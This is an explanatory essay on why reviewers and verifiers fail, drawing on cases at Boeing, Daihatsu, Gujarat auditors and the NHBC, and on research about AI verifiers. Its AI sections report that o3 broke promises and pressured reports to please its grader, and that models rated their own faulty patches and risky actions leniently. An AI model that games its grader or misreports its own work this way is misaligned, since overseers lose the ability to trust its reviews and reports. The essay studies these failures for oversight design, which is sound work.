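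The inquiry saw signs that the Building Research Establishment (BRE), which tested Celotex's insulation, wanted to keep existing customers happy at the expense of rigour. According to the passage quoted by The Construction Index, BRE knew that companies were liable to manipulate their relationship with it for commercial advantage.

The National House Building Council (NHBC) insures new homes and also used to check building plans against the regulations, a job English builders could give to a private firm instead of the local council. The inquiry found that the NHBC had not kept this work free of commercial pressure. It knew that many tall buildings had combustible insulation in their outer walls, contrary to official guidance, and was unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how common this was. A reviewer in this position can do harm by keeping quiet about a pattern that only it can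 see, even if it never dishonestly approves a particular product.

The council's own building control department, not the NHBC, approved the Grenfell refurbishment. Public reviewers can fail too, and removing the profit motive would not by itself have prevented the fire. The inquiry nonetheless recommended that an independent panel consider removing commercial interests from building control. The Building Control Independent Panel has since reported conflicts of interest, but also fragmentation, uneven capacity and inconsistent oversight.

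### What takes the place of pay for an AI verifier

An AI verifier earns no fees and has no clients to lose, but its developer decides what to reward in its training, where to deploy it and when to replace it with another model.

Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer could score a code reviewer on how many known faults it finds or on how often programmers accept its comments. These measures reward different behaviour. If the score depends on programmers' approval, an unwelcome warning lowers it, but a missed fault lowers it only if somebody already knows about the fault. OpenAI faced a similar choice, and accepted that its reviewer would find a smaller share of faults in order to keep programmers' trust. This balance resembles the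 condition for human reviewers, except that the model's incentive is a score rather than money.

The comparison holds only if models act on what they believe the grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on OpenAI's o3 model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Graders mostly reward what developers intend, so a model that aims to please its grader will usually behave like one that aims to do what its developer intends. To tell them apart, the researchers had to make the two aims conflict.

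Researchers trained copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another learned the reverse. The researchers didn't describe this conflict in the prompt because a capable model might have recognised it as a test. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. Any difference in the copies' behaviour would show how far the model follows its grader.

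In one test, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, and the model must then choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task. A version from late in o3's training broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from early in training, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

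Højmark and colleagues also planted beliefs about trivial style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an imaginary European law. Training made much less difference when two of the other parties disagreed, so the later versions probably had not just become better at absorbing the documents.

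The result is similar to that in Gujarat, where firms reported differently under two sets of rules. In both cases, much the same judge behaved differently when the rewards, or its beliefs about them, changed. A verifier would therefore plausibly judge in whatever way it believes earns a high score.

The experiment does not show that such a verifier would favour its developer. In the promise test, the model followed the grader against the wishes of OpenAI's own leadership. Unlike a captured auditor, which does what its client wants, a model like this does what the grader rewards. That matches what the developer wants only if the developer has designed the grader that way, on purpose or by accident. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it thought honesty would score well, so a developer might get a strict verifier by rewarding it for finding planted faults.

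The evidence is also narrow. It comes from one training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and from versions of o3 that had received no safety training. The models were doing tasks, not reviewing someone else's work. Højmark and colleagues note that their method may stop working on models that can tell when somebody has planted a belief.

Replacing one verifier with another could produce a lenient one even if the model has no interest in its score. Suppose a company tries ten versions of a code reviewer and keeps the one that draws the fewest complaints from engineers. It may have chosen the most accurate version or the one that misses the most faults, and it can't tell which from complaints alone. The plants in Gujarat chose auditors in much the same way, but they were probably looking for lenient ones.

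Developers also have good reasons to want a strict reviewer. A bug in Anthropic's code costs Anthropic money, whereas a polluting plant in Gujarat saved money when its auditor lied, and other people breathed the smoke. In everyday code review, the developer's interest therefore largely matches the purpose of the review. The two are more likely to conflict when a finding would delay a release or when the harm would fall on people outside the company, and safety evaluations often involve both.

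### Who chooses the outside auditors

Outside auditors could correct for this if they do not depend on the developer. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up these terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

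*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that all six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire their own auditors by December 31, with no deadline for the auditors to finish. Because the auditor also reports to the board committee, the committee could shield it from the managers whose work it examines. But the committee can't replace an authority that acts for the public, because directors have a duty to the company.

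The accord also does not define independence. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it does not specify who is qualified to do the audits or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to leave the main risks out of its assessment. Two companies could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. The gap is real, although Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules.

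The problem is worse for an audit firm that specialises in the most advanced AI models, because it may have only a handful of possible clients and losing one would be serious. Its auditors may also hope to work for those clients. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, notes that few people have the necessary skills and that AI companies often lure them away with lucrative offers. The prospect of a job can influence an auditor even at a nonprofit such as METR, which takes no payment from the companies it assesses.

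### Licensed verifiers and compulsory insurance

Several proposals would give outside review a legal basis through independent verification organisations. The government would set safety outcomes and license private organisations to certify that developers meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed the idea as "regulatory markets", and the nonprofit Fathom has written model legislation based on a version by the policy writer Dean Ball.

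AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* opposes the usual form of these proposals but fairly summarizes the case for them. Legislators and agencies understand advanced AI less well than the companies that build it, and any rules they fix in advance will soon be out of date. Private verifiers would work more closely with the technology, and competition would push them to improve their standards. The FAA delegates to manufacturers' engineers for much the same reasons.

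The idea has made some progress in the United States. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, which would report to federal overseers. It grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a June discussion draft that already provided for independent verification. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company defend itself in court. A California bill that would have shielded certified developers from liability failed, and Virginia has ordered a study.

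AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay their verifiers. Competition pushes a service toward what its customers want, and a developer may want a quick certificate more than a thorough review. In Gujarat, competition among audit firms drove prices too low to cover the measurements. Legal protection adds to the pressure, because a certificate that protects a company in court is worth a great deal. In Tirole's model, the agent will pay more for silence when the secret is worth more.

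The government can revoke a verifier's licence, which could be a heavy penalty for one with several large clients. But Gujarat's auditors were licensed too, and the threat of losing their licences had little effect until somebody repeated their measurements. The objection is therefore strongest against schemes that license verifiers without checking their work. A government could keep the licences, assign verifiers to developers at random, pay them from a levy on the industry and have a second team repeat part of their work. This would closely resemble the reform that worked in Gujarat, although with so few developers and verifiers, random assignment would do less to keep them from getting to know each other.

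AI Frontiers prefers to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay for the harm out of its own capital, so it has a reason to assess that risk carefully even if no regulator is watching. If an insurer covers a developer for up to $50 million, and a careless assessment raises the chance of a full claim by one percentage point, the carelessness costs the insurer $500,000 on average. That is ten times what the reviewer in the earlier example lost by being honest. Insurers may come to require audits in any case. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher whose new institute Kahn describes, expects insurers, investors and large corporate customers to do so. An auditor hired by an insurer would have little reason to flatter the developer.

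Insurance also has weaknesses. The developer still chooses its insurer, and may choose the one that scrutinizes it least. Insurers learn from past claims, but there are few for advanced AI, and an insurer that charges too little to cover a rare disaster can make money for years before it discovers the mistake. The worst accidents could also cost far more than any policy covers or any insurer owns, and an insurer has no financial reason to worry about losses beyond what it can be made to pay.

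## Reviewers employed by the developer

The developer decides its reviewers' pay, promotions and layoffs, so they depend on it more than an outside laboratory with several clients would. Employment can also sway reviewers who never think about money, because employees tend to share a project's aims and may have helped build what they are judging.

Boeing's delegated unit is the best-documented case. US law requires the unit's members to act independently of Boeing, their employer. After two crashes, investigators examined whether they could.

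### How the Boeing unit works

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers to act for it. Some worked for manufacturers and some were independent consultants, but each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which authorises whole companies instead. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009. Because it had long experience of delegation, it could appoint unit members to act for the FAA with little involvement from the agency, and by 2019 it had about 1,500 of them.

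Unit members approve designs, witness tests and inspect whether parts and aircraft match the approved design. The FAA is supposed to review their work according to risk before it certifies the aircraft. During this work, members are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* (2024). Boeing must give them enough authority and keep their other duties from interfering.

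An FAA office in Seattle oversaw the unit. In 2019 the office had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and the unit had more than sixty members for each of those engineers. The engineers also had to do the certification work that the FAA had not delegated.

Unit members normally took their concerns to Boeing managers and advisers, who passed information about certification issues to the FAA. Members could contact the FAA directly on narrow technical points, such as how to apply an accepted method of showing compliance. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, concluded that this arrangement kept members from communicating their concerns freely. The FAA had willingly accepted the arrangement because it wanted its specialists to receive fewer questions.

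The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no specific requirement for unit members to report concerns to the FAA. The agency could remove members who performed badly, but it seldom removed anyone it had delegated to, and one earlier case took more than three years. A former Boeing engineer who had served under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and believed this check no longer existed.

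### Concerns about MCAS

The 737 MAX has two sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, but MCAS read only one at a time. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer who was also a unit member emailed colleagues to ask whether this left MCAS vulnerable if a single sensor failed.

The House committee traced what happened next through company emails. On June 13, 2016, a test pilot found that MCAS was working against the pilot's attempts to trim the plane (adjust the tail so the nose stays where the pilot wants it). The same unit member saw in the flight data that MCAS was making the plane oscillate, and recommended that Boeing log and examine the problem. Two days later an engineer, whom the committee does not identify as a unit member, asked what would happen if the sensor gave faulty data. A colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately,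 but it did not do so in either crash.

When another engineer raised questions about the same problem, a colleague replied that it was probably not a safety issue, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could eventually find the plane badly out of trim. A meeting on June 22 settled the matter. The minutes record an easy fix for the trimming problem, "no real requirement violation", and no need for further flight tests or a redesign to deal with faulty sensors. Boeing made minor adjustments to MCAS, but nobody passed the unit member's concerns to the FAA.

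Boeing told the committee that a group of technical experts and pilots had considered repeated activation caused by a faulty sensor and judged that a crew could manage it with well-understood techniques. They were wrong. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes before the Indonesian crash, and four times before the Ethiopian one. Still, they seem to have reached this judgement after an open discussion, and the emails look worse in hindsight. The committee's majority staff believe that the FAA might have examined the aircraft more closely if it had known of the concerns, which is plausible but can't be tested.

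The committee found other cases in which unit members knew something important that the FAA did not. At least four members had worked on or received internal documents recording that a pilot's slow response to an MCAS malfunction could be catastrophic. Another member knew in 2017 that the warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft. The committee blamed a too-narrow view of what compliance requires. The rules allowed that view, so members could meet the formal requirements of the job without telling the FAA what they knew.

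### What the unit's members reported

In November 2016, about four months before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed its unit members about pressure from the company. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. More than 520 members responded, perhaps a third of the unit. Thirty-nine percent said they had perceived undue pressure, and 80 percent of that group said it had happened more than once. Among all respondents, 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

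Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97 percent of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. That is a good result for the company's training, but a member can know how to report pressure and still expect to suffer for doing so. Muilenburg also said that competitive pressure never took priority over safety. Boeing's chief engineer, John Hamilton, added that the company regularly trained managers in how to treat unit members, and that the FAA had audited the company's follow-up and agreed with it.

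The survey measured perceptions, and members who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. The figures also don't show how many people changed a finding. Some may have felt pressure and resisted it, as they are legally expected to do. But the survey could not count anyone who had adopted the company's view so fully that its demands no longer felt like pressure.

Earlier FAA investigations had found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing Boeing instead. Under a settlement signed in December 2015, whoever held the unit's two most senior positions could no longer advocate for the company.

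The concerns continued after the crashes. In a 2021 FAA survey, 35 percent of a sample of 32 unit members raised concerns about their independence. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly range from a fifth to a half, but even a fifth would mean hundreds of members. The inspector general found the unit's independence inadequate that same year, based on its structure rather than its members' opinions.

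Managers also reportedly shopped for a cooperative inspector, which they could do without threatening anyone. Suppose each inspector has a 20 percent chance of passing a doubtful part. If a manager can ask five inspectors in turn and refusals leave no record, the chance that at least one passes it is 67 percent, even if every inspector judges honestly. The bias comes from letting the manager choose the inspector, as in Gujarat, where plants chose their own auditors.

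### Boeing's reforms and the 2024 panel

In 2019, after the crashes, Boeing launched an internal portal called Speak Up, where employees can report safety concerns and unit members can report undue pressure. It also announced that all its engineers would report to the chief engineer, who answers directly to the chief executive. In 2021 it separated the administration of the unit from the design engineers and the business divisions. In 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson, a neutral adviser to whom unit members can take any work-related concern.

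Congress had meanwhile ordered a review by an expert panel that included people from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and other manufacturers. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the panel held more than 250 interviews, read over 4,000 pages of company documents and analysed seven surveys. The FAA published the conclusions, which are solely the panel's.

The panel found that the new structure gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere with unit members or retaliate against them. Some opportunities remained, particularly through salaries and the rankings used to decide whom the company furloughs first. Some members said their managers had treated them differently, or had moved them to other work without their requesting it, after they raised concerns about interference.

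Despite the reorganisation, some engineers in the unit still reported to their old supervisors and had little or no contact with their new ones. Boeing's yearly audit of how well these engineers performed their FAA duties also involved the company supervisor who controlled their pay and careers. This conflict of interest could matter even if the supervisor said nothing improper.

US law prohibits interference with unit members, and defines it as either conflicting duties or blatant and egregious behaviour, such as threats, meant to influence their work. That definition fits a manager who shouts at a member, but it is hard to apply to a small pay rise, because the manager can give many innocent reasons for the amount and the member may never learn that it could have been larger.

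Concerns could still get lost. Many employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved the concerns managers heard. A manager could also end up investigating a report from within their own chain of command. The unit member who questioned MCAS in 2015 and 2016 had likewise relied on colleagues to deal with the problem.

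Greater independence also caused problems. Some unit members and other engineers had become reluctant to discuss compliance with one another because they feared an argument would count as interference. If that reluctance spreads, the FAA loses some of the expertise that led it to delegate. The panel also heard that FAA staff had asked unit members about matters outside their authorised work, and recommended that the agency stop pressing them for such information. That protects members from conflicting loyalties, but it is hard to reconcile with the House committee's wish for unit members to tell the FAA more.

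The panel could not determine how well the reforms worked, because Boeing gave it no measurements of their effects. The panel's own evidence came mostly from interviews, and some interviewees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The safest conclusion is that Boeing removed some of the means of retaliation, but whether unit members now make different findings is unknown.

### Fear, loyalty and authorship

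Reviewers employed by the developer can be biased because they fear for their careers, identify with the project, or have to review their own work. These causes often occur together, but a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

Fear leads some reviewers to keep quiet about problems they recognize, or to understate them. A company can help by taking decisions about reviewers' pay and layoffs away from the managers whose projects they review, which is roughly what Boeing has tried to do. If fear was the obstacle, the reviewers should then report more problems.

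Identification changes what reviewers believe. Engineers who have spent years trying to make an aircraft succeed may sincerely accept a colleague's reassurance that an outsider would question. They may also slip from asking whether something is safe to asking whether it breaks a requirement, as the minutes of the June 2016 meeting suggest. Protecting their salaries will not help much, since they aren't holding anything back. Reviewers from another project would be better because they have less invested in the answer.

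Reviewing one's own work is a problem even for someone with no career to protect and no loyalty to the project. Designers know what they meant to do and easily read it into what they did. An assumption that seemed too obvious to check during design will probably still seem obvious during review. In Boeing's 2016 survey, some respondents named the dual role of unit member and technical expert as a source of undue pressure. The simplest remedy is to have another qualified person do the review, even someone on the same team.

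Fear does not explain the MCAS emails well. The unit member put the concerns in writing twice, and other engineers asked similar questions, apparently without much hesitation. The concerns stopped because colleagues answered them and nothing obliged anyone to go further. Identification explains this better, although the emails cannot show whether fear kept anyone from bypassing colleagues and going to the FAA. The surveys are stronger evidence of fear, because members said directly that they worried about consequences.

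AI verifiers also review their own work, although they have no careers, and researchers can isolate the effect of authorship better in models than in people. They can show a model exactly the same work twice and change only whether the model appears to have produced it. They can't do this with an engineer, who would remember having designed the part.

### Self-attribution bias

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, ran this test on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They asked models to rate a piece of work in three arrangements. In the first, the work appeared in a new conversation as something the user had supplied. In the second, the model produced the work and rated it in the same reply. In the third, the work appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

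The models tended to rate identical work as more correct and less risky when it appeared to be their own, which Khullar and colleagues call self-attribution bias. Every model showed the bias, though not in every kind of task. In one code review test, it made a model five times as likely to approve a change with a security flaw.

The clearest measurements come from an experiment on code correctness. Models wrote patches (proposed changes) for real software problems and rated them on a ten-point scale. The researchers used each project's own tests to establish which patches worked, then compared the ratings with the results. They summarised the comparison as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. A reviewer who guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

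| How the model saw its own patch | AUROC | Pairs of patches ranked the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| In a new conversation, supplied by the user | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| As its own earlier turn | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| In the same reply in which it wrote the patch | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

The models raised their ratings of bad patches more than those of good ones, which brought the two groups' ratings closer together. This is worse than adding two points to every rating, because a uniform increase would leave the patches correctly ranked and their developer could correct for it by raising the pass mark.

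Some individual changes were extreme. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when it saw the action in a new conversation, and 0 when the action appeared to be its own. Models occasionally became much harsher on themselves instead, but this was five to ten times less common.

In a new conversation, a model's average ratings of patches typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Where the patch appeared in the conversation mattered far more. Letting the model reason for longer before answering did not consistently help, so careless reading is probably not the only cause.

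Ordinary testing can easily miss the bias. When models rated patches written by another model, the score stayed at 0.99 even if the conversation presented the patches as their own. A developer who tests a reviewer on a standard collection of code it didn't write could therefore find it excellent, set a pass mark accordingly, and then let through more bad patches than expected once the reviewer judges its own patches.

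The developer can easily remedy this by copying the work into a new conversation and asking for the review there. Khullar and colleagues used this arrangement as the baseline for measuring the bias, so their ratings alone could not prove that a model is fair to its own work in a new conversation. But the software tests provide an outside standard, and a score of 0.99 leaves little room for improvement. A developer may still be tempted to ask for the review as a follow-up question, because this is simpler and reuses computation the model has already done.

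The tasks were short and fairly simple, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Khullar and colleagues did not test how the bias develops over long projects in which an agent takes hundreds of steps. The bias also differs from collusion, in which a model would deliberately protect a copy of itself. The models in this study probably weren't doing that, but a developer who relied on them would have received some of the same false assurances.

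### Errors that reviewers share

A new conversation hides who wrote the work, but it doesn't give the model new knowledge. If the model misunderstood a software library when it wrote the code, a second copy will probably misunderstand it the same way. A second engineer with the same training and manuals can have this problem too.

Boeing assumed, for example, that pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction within four seconds, as they would if the motor that trims the tail ran out of control. FAA guidance used the same figure for that older kind of failure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies to support the guidance, and accident records suggested that pilots can take much longer. An FAA engineer completely independent of Boeing could still have checked the figure against the agency's own guidance and approved it.

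The cost of shared error is easy to calculate. Suppose that each of two reviewers misses a fraction *p* of all faults. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both reviewers always miss the same faults. The fraction that both miss is then

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of faults and their misses are independent, together they miss 1 percent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they miss 5.5 percent, which is slightly worse than a single reviewer who misses 5 percent. Out of 1,000 faults, the first reviewer misses 100, and an independent second reviewer would catch 90 of those, while the correlated one would catch only 45.

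Adding reviewers may not help much. Reviewers' misses could have a correlation of 0.5 because, for half of the faults, the reviewers either all catch a fault or all miss it, while they judge the other half independently. Two such reviewers would miss 55 faults in 1,000. Five would still miss about 50, because all five would miss the same ones. A developer could truthfully report that five reviewers had approved the code, even though the fifth had added almost nothing.

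In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, the two models did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

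After allowing for other differences, such as accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on their mistakes slightly more often, by about two percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and nearly seven on the larger. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This weakens the hope that better models will check each other better. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of the overlap, since two good models might agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

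The same study tested what happens when a model's answers replace the answer key. The judging model gave weaker models credit for mistakes it shared with them, and overstated the accuracy of models from its own company especially. It also underrated models better than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it would have got wrong. An AI company that grades a new model with an older one could run into both problems.

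These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often a second model is wrong because the first one is. They are therefore not the kind of correlation used in the formula. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would agree on some of them more often than chance predicts.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to the quantity in the formula. It compares the errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Each pair of models had errors that correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, although the three models come from different companies. The usual range for human forecasters is about 0.1 to 0.3. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training barely changed the figures.

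If two code reviewers each missed 10 percent of faults and their errors had a correlation of 0.77, the average in that study, about 8 percent of faults would get past both. Adding the second reviewer would therefore reduce missed faults only from 10 percent to 8. But forecasters are more likely than code reviewers to share errors, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, while a sufficiently careful reviewer can find a fault in a program.

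Neither study covers code review, where the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's reviewer performed worse on Codex's code. Shared errors would produce that result, but the faults in that code may also have been harder to find. In the study by Khullar and colleagues, however, models reviewing their own patches in a new conversation separated the good from the bad almost perfectly, so they can't have repeated many of their own errors as reviewers on those tasks.

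A reviewer can share the author's errors without being captured. It may have no bias towards the developer, and it would make the same mistakes on a rival's code. But the effect still favours the developer, because a fault that both models miss leads to approval, never rejection. A developer that wants a quick release has little reason to look for a reviewer that misses different faults.

Using another company's model as the reviewer, as the UT Austin slides recommend, probably helps a little. A different kind of check, such as running the code or using a proof checker, should help more, unless the tests or the statement to be proved already contain the same misunderstanding.

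## Schedule pressure on the review

A reviewer who is well paid, safe from retaliation and new to the work can still run short of time. Reviewers cannot finish checking a product until the designers have finished making it, so the review comes near the end of the schedule. If the release date is fixed, any delay in the design leaves less time for the review.

### How a delay leads to a doubtful pass

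Suppose a developer announces that it will release a new product in twelve weeks. Design and construction take the first eight weeks, and a safety test takes week 9. If the product fails, engineers can repair it in week 10 and repeat the test in week 11, with a week to spare, so the failure does not delay the release.

Now suppose the design takes three weeks longer than planned. The test moves to week 12, and a failure would push the repair and the second test into weeks 13 and 14. If each week of delay costs the developer $1 million, a failed test now costs $2 million, even though the product, the test and the tester haven't changed.

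Often the result is doubtful rather than a clear failure, perhaps because an instrument malfunctioned or a reading was barely within the limit. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the product has a fault that would later cost the developer $10 million. Passing the product then costs the developer $1 million on average, while settling the doubt takes the same two weeks and costs $2 million. The developer is better off passing the product unless the chance of a fault is above 20 percent. Under the original plan, settling the doubt would have cost almost nothing.

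The developer's calculations leave out any harm to customers that it does not have to pay for. The tester also has personal reasons to prefer a pass. Withholding one will certainly cause a delay, and everyone will know the tester caused it, whereas the fault may not exist or may appear years later, when nobody remembers the test.

Overruns like this are common even when each stage of a project is fairly reliable. If five stages come before the review and each has an 80 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is 33 percent.

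Lack of time also weakens an honest review, because a reviewer who runs fewer tests finds fewer faults. One rushed review is not capture, but if the design regularly overruns and the release date never moves, what the reviewer finds will come to depend on the developer's schedule. The IEEE's managerial independence lets reviewers set their own schedule, but this helps little if the product goes on sale before they finish.

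### Why waiting times climb so steeply

Many reviewers handle a stream of small requests instead of one large test, and they experience schedule pressure as a queue. Consider a reviewer who needs an hour on average for each request. Requests arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. If *ρ* is the reviewer's load, meaning the share of working time that reviews take up, the standard model of such a queue gives an average wait before a review begins of

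*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) hours

| Load | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 hour |
| 80 percent | 4 hours |
| 90 percent | 9 hours |
| 95 percent | 19 hours |

The wait climbs as load rises because a reviewer needs idle time to catch up after a busy spell. At 95 percent load, the reviewer has only three idle minutes in an average hour. Above 100 percent, the queue keeps growing. At the same load, requests wait less if the team is larger or if they all take equally long to review, but the wait still climbs steeply.

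When a reviewer spends an hour on each request and is busy 45 percent of the time, requests wait about 50 minutes. If the number of requests doubles, the wait rises to nine hours. Spending 45 minutes on each request cuts the wait to about an hour and a half. Nobody will see the faults the reviewer misses by reading faster, although everyone in the queue will notice the shorter wait.

### Daihatsu

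The Daihatsu scandal began in April 2023, after an insider reported the carmaker to an outside body. Before a side-impact test on cars for overseas markets, staff had cut notches in the back of the plastic door trim so that it would break without leaving sharp edges. The production cars had no such notches. The tester believed that failing the test would make Daihatsu miss its development and sales dates.

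In May, Daihatsu disclosed a second case. The rules required it to test two hybrid models by crashing each side into a pole. It had tested the left side with an official watching. It was allowed to file its own results for the right side, but had not run that test. With no time or spare car left, staff submitted the left-side results for both sides. Daihatsu ran the missing test that month and the car passed, according to *調査報告書* (2023), the full report by ダイハツ工業株式会社 第三者委員会, the outside panel Daihatsu had asked to investigate.

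The panel, made up of two lawyers and a former transport ministry official, interviewed 147 people and surveyed almost 3,700. In December it reported irregularities in another 174 items across 25 categories of test, affecting 64 models and three engines (Toyota, *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications*, 2023). In 143 of these cases staff had put false information in the documents for the authorities. In 28 they had tampered with the car or the equipment, and in three they had altered the underlying data.

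The panel's summary, ダイハツ工業株式会社 第三者委員会's *調査報告書（概要版）* (2023), describes almost exactly the process in the twelve-week example. Daihatsu saw fast development as its advantage over other carmakers. It planned each project as if every stage would go smoothly, and it could hardly ever postpone a sales date. Styling decisions tended to take a long time, and design problems caused further delays. Certification came last, so it had to absorb all of these delays. Colleagues elsewhere in the company assumed that cars would pass, and considered it unthinkable to change the schedule because one had failed.

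Crash testers were under the most pressure. A crash test destroys the car, and Daihatsu limited the number of test cars to save money. The panel's chair, Makoto Kaiami, told reporters that employees faced "intense pressure to pass crash tests on their first attempt" (Osaki, *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests*).

In some side-impact tests, the computer that was supposed to detect the crash and fire the airbags did not exist yet. Staff set the airbags off with a timer and filed the results, although they knew the rules required the car to fire them itself. In some pedestrian-safety tests, the impact was faster than the rules allowed. The cars had passed this harder test, but staff recorded a lower speed to avoid explaining the difference.

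The panel found almost no sign that Daihatsu's managers had ordered or knowingly tolerated the false results. Managers knew little about certification, so staff saw no point in asking them for help. Schedule pressure was enough to produce false results without an instruction. But after errors in certification documents in 2019 and 2020, two departments warned a meeting attended by top executives that development needed more time if the cars Daihatsu tested were to match the ones it sold. The company kept its existing process and added two weeks.

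The panel blamed management for promoting fast development without guarding against misconduct. Toyota acknowledged that the extra models it had ordered from Daihatsu since 2013 may have been a burden.

Tight schedules gave staff a reason to cheat, but they probably weren't the only cause. The oldest case dates from 1989, and cases became more common from 2014. The increase fits the growing workload, but since 2013 a single department had also carried out many of the crash tests, written up the results and prepared the documents for the authorities. Nobody else checked whether those documents matched the test reports, so staff could cheat undetected. Some of the increase may also reflect better records of recent tests.

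Most of the cars seem to have met the standards after all. *ダイハツ工業（株）の型式指定申請における不正行為の報告について* (国土交通省, 2023), a notice from Japan's transport ministry, lists 142 cases involving cars for the Japanese market and records that Daihatsu's own checks had cleared 141 of them. TÜV Rheinland's Japanese subsidiary reviewed Daihatsu's methods. Staff who were confident that a car was safe were therefore usually right, but they could still miss a problem they weren't looking for. The exception was one of the designs whose airbags they had fired with a timer. When Daihatsu re-examined it, it found that the doors might not unlock as required after a side impact.

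In January 2024 the ministry ordered Daihatsu to base its development schedules on the staff and test cars it actually had, and to stop certification from absorbing delays elsewhere (国土交通省's *自動車の型式指定申請に係る違反の是正命令* (2024)). In June 2023 Daihatsu had already moved its certification office out of the development division and split in two the department that both developed and evaluated vehicle performance. The panel thought the first change would make certification more objective, but worried that the office might lose touch with the engineers and give them weaker guidance on the rules. It warned that the second change could be a formality if people kept working together to get cars through the tests.

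### Schedule pressure at Boeing

Boeing used countdown clocks during the development of the 737 MAX, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The clocks are less direct evidence of schedule pressure than what came later, because they show that managers wanted employees to think about the deadline, but not that anyone lowered a standard to meet it.

In May 2024 Boeing surveyed about 2,100 manufacturing employees, and only 47 percent responded favourably to the statement that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024) published the result. Some of the other 53 percent may have given a neutral answer, so they did not all necessarily believe that their team had lowered its standards. The respondents also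 built aircraft, so their answers are little evidence about unit members.

Boeing itself concluded that schedule pressure was still significant, and managers reported about as much of it as the people they supervised. By then the FAA had capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, compared with as many as 52 in 2018. Slower production had evidently not removed the pressure, although the survey cannot show whether it had been worse before.

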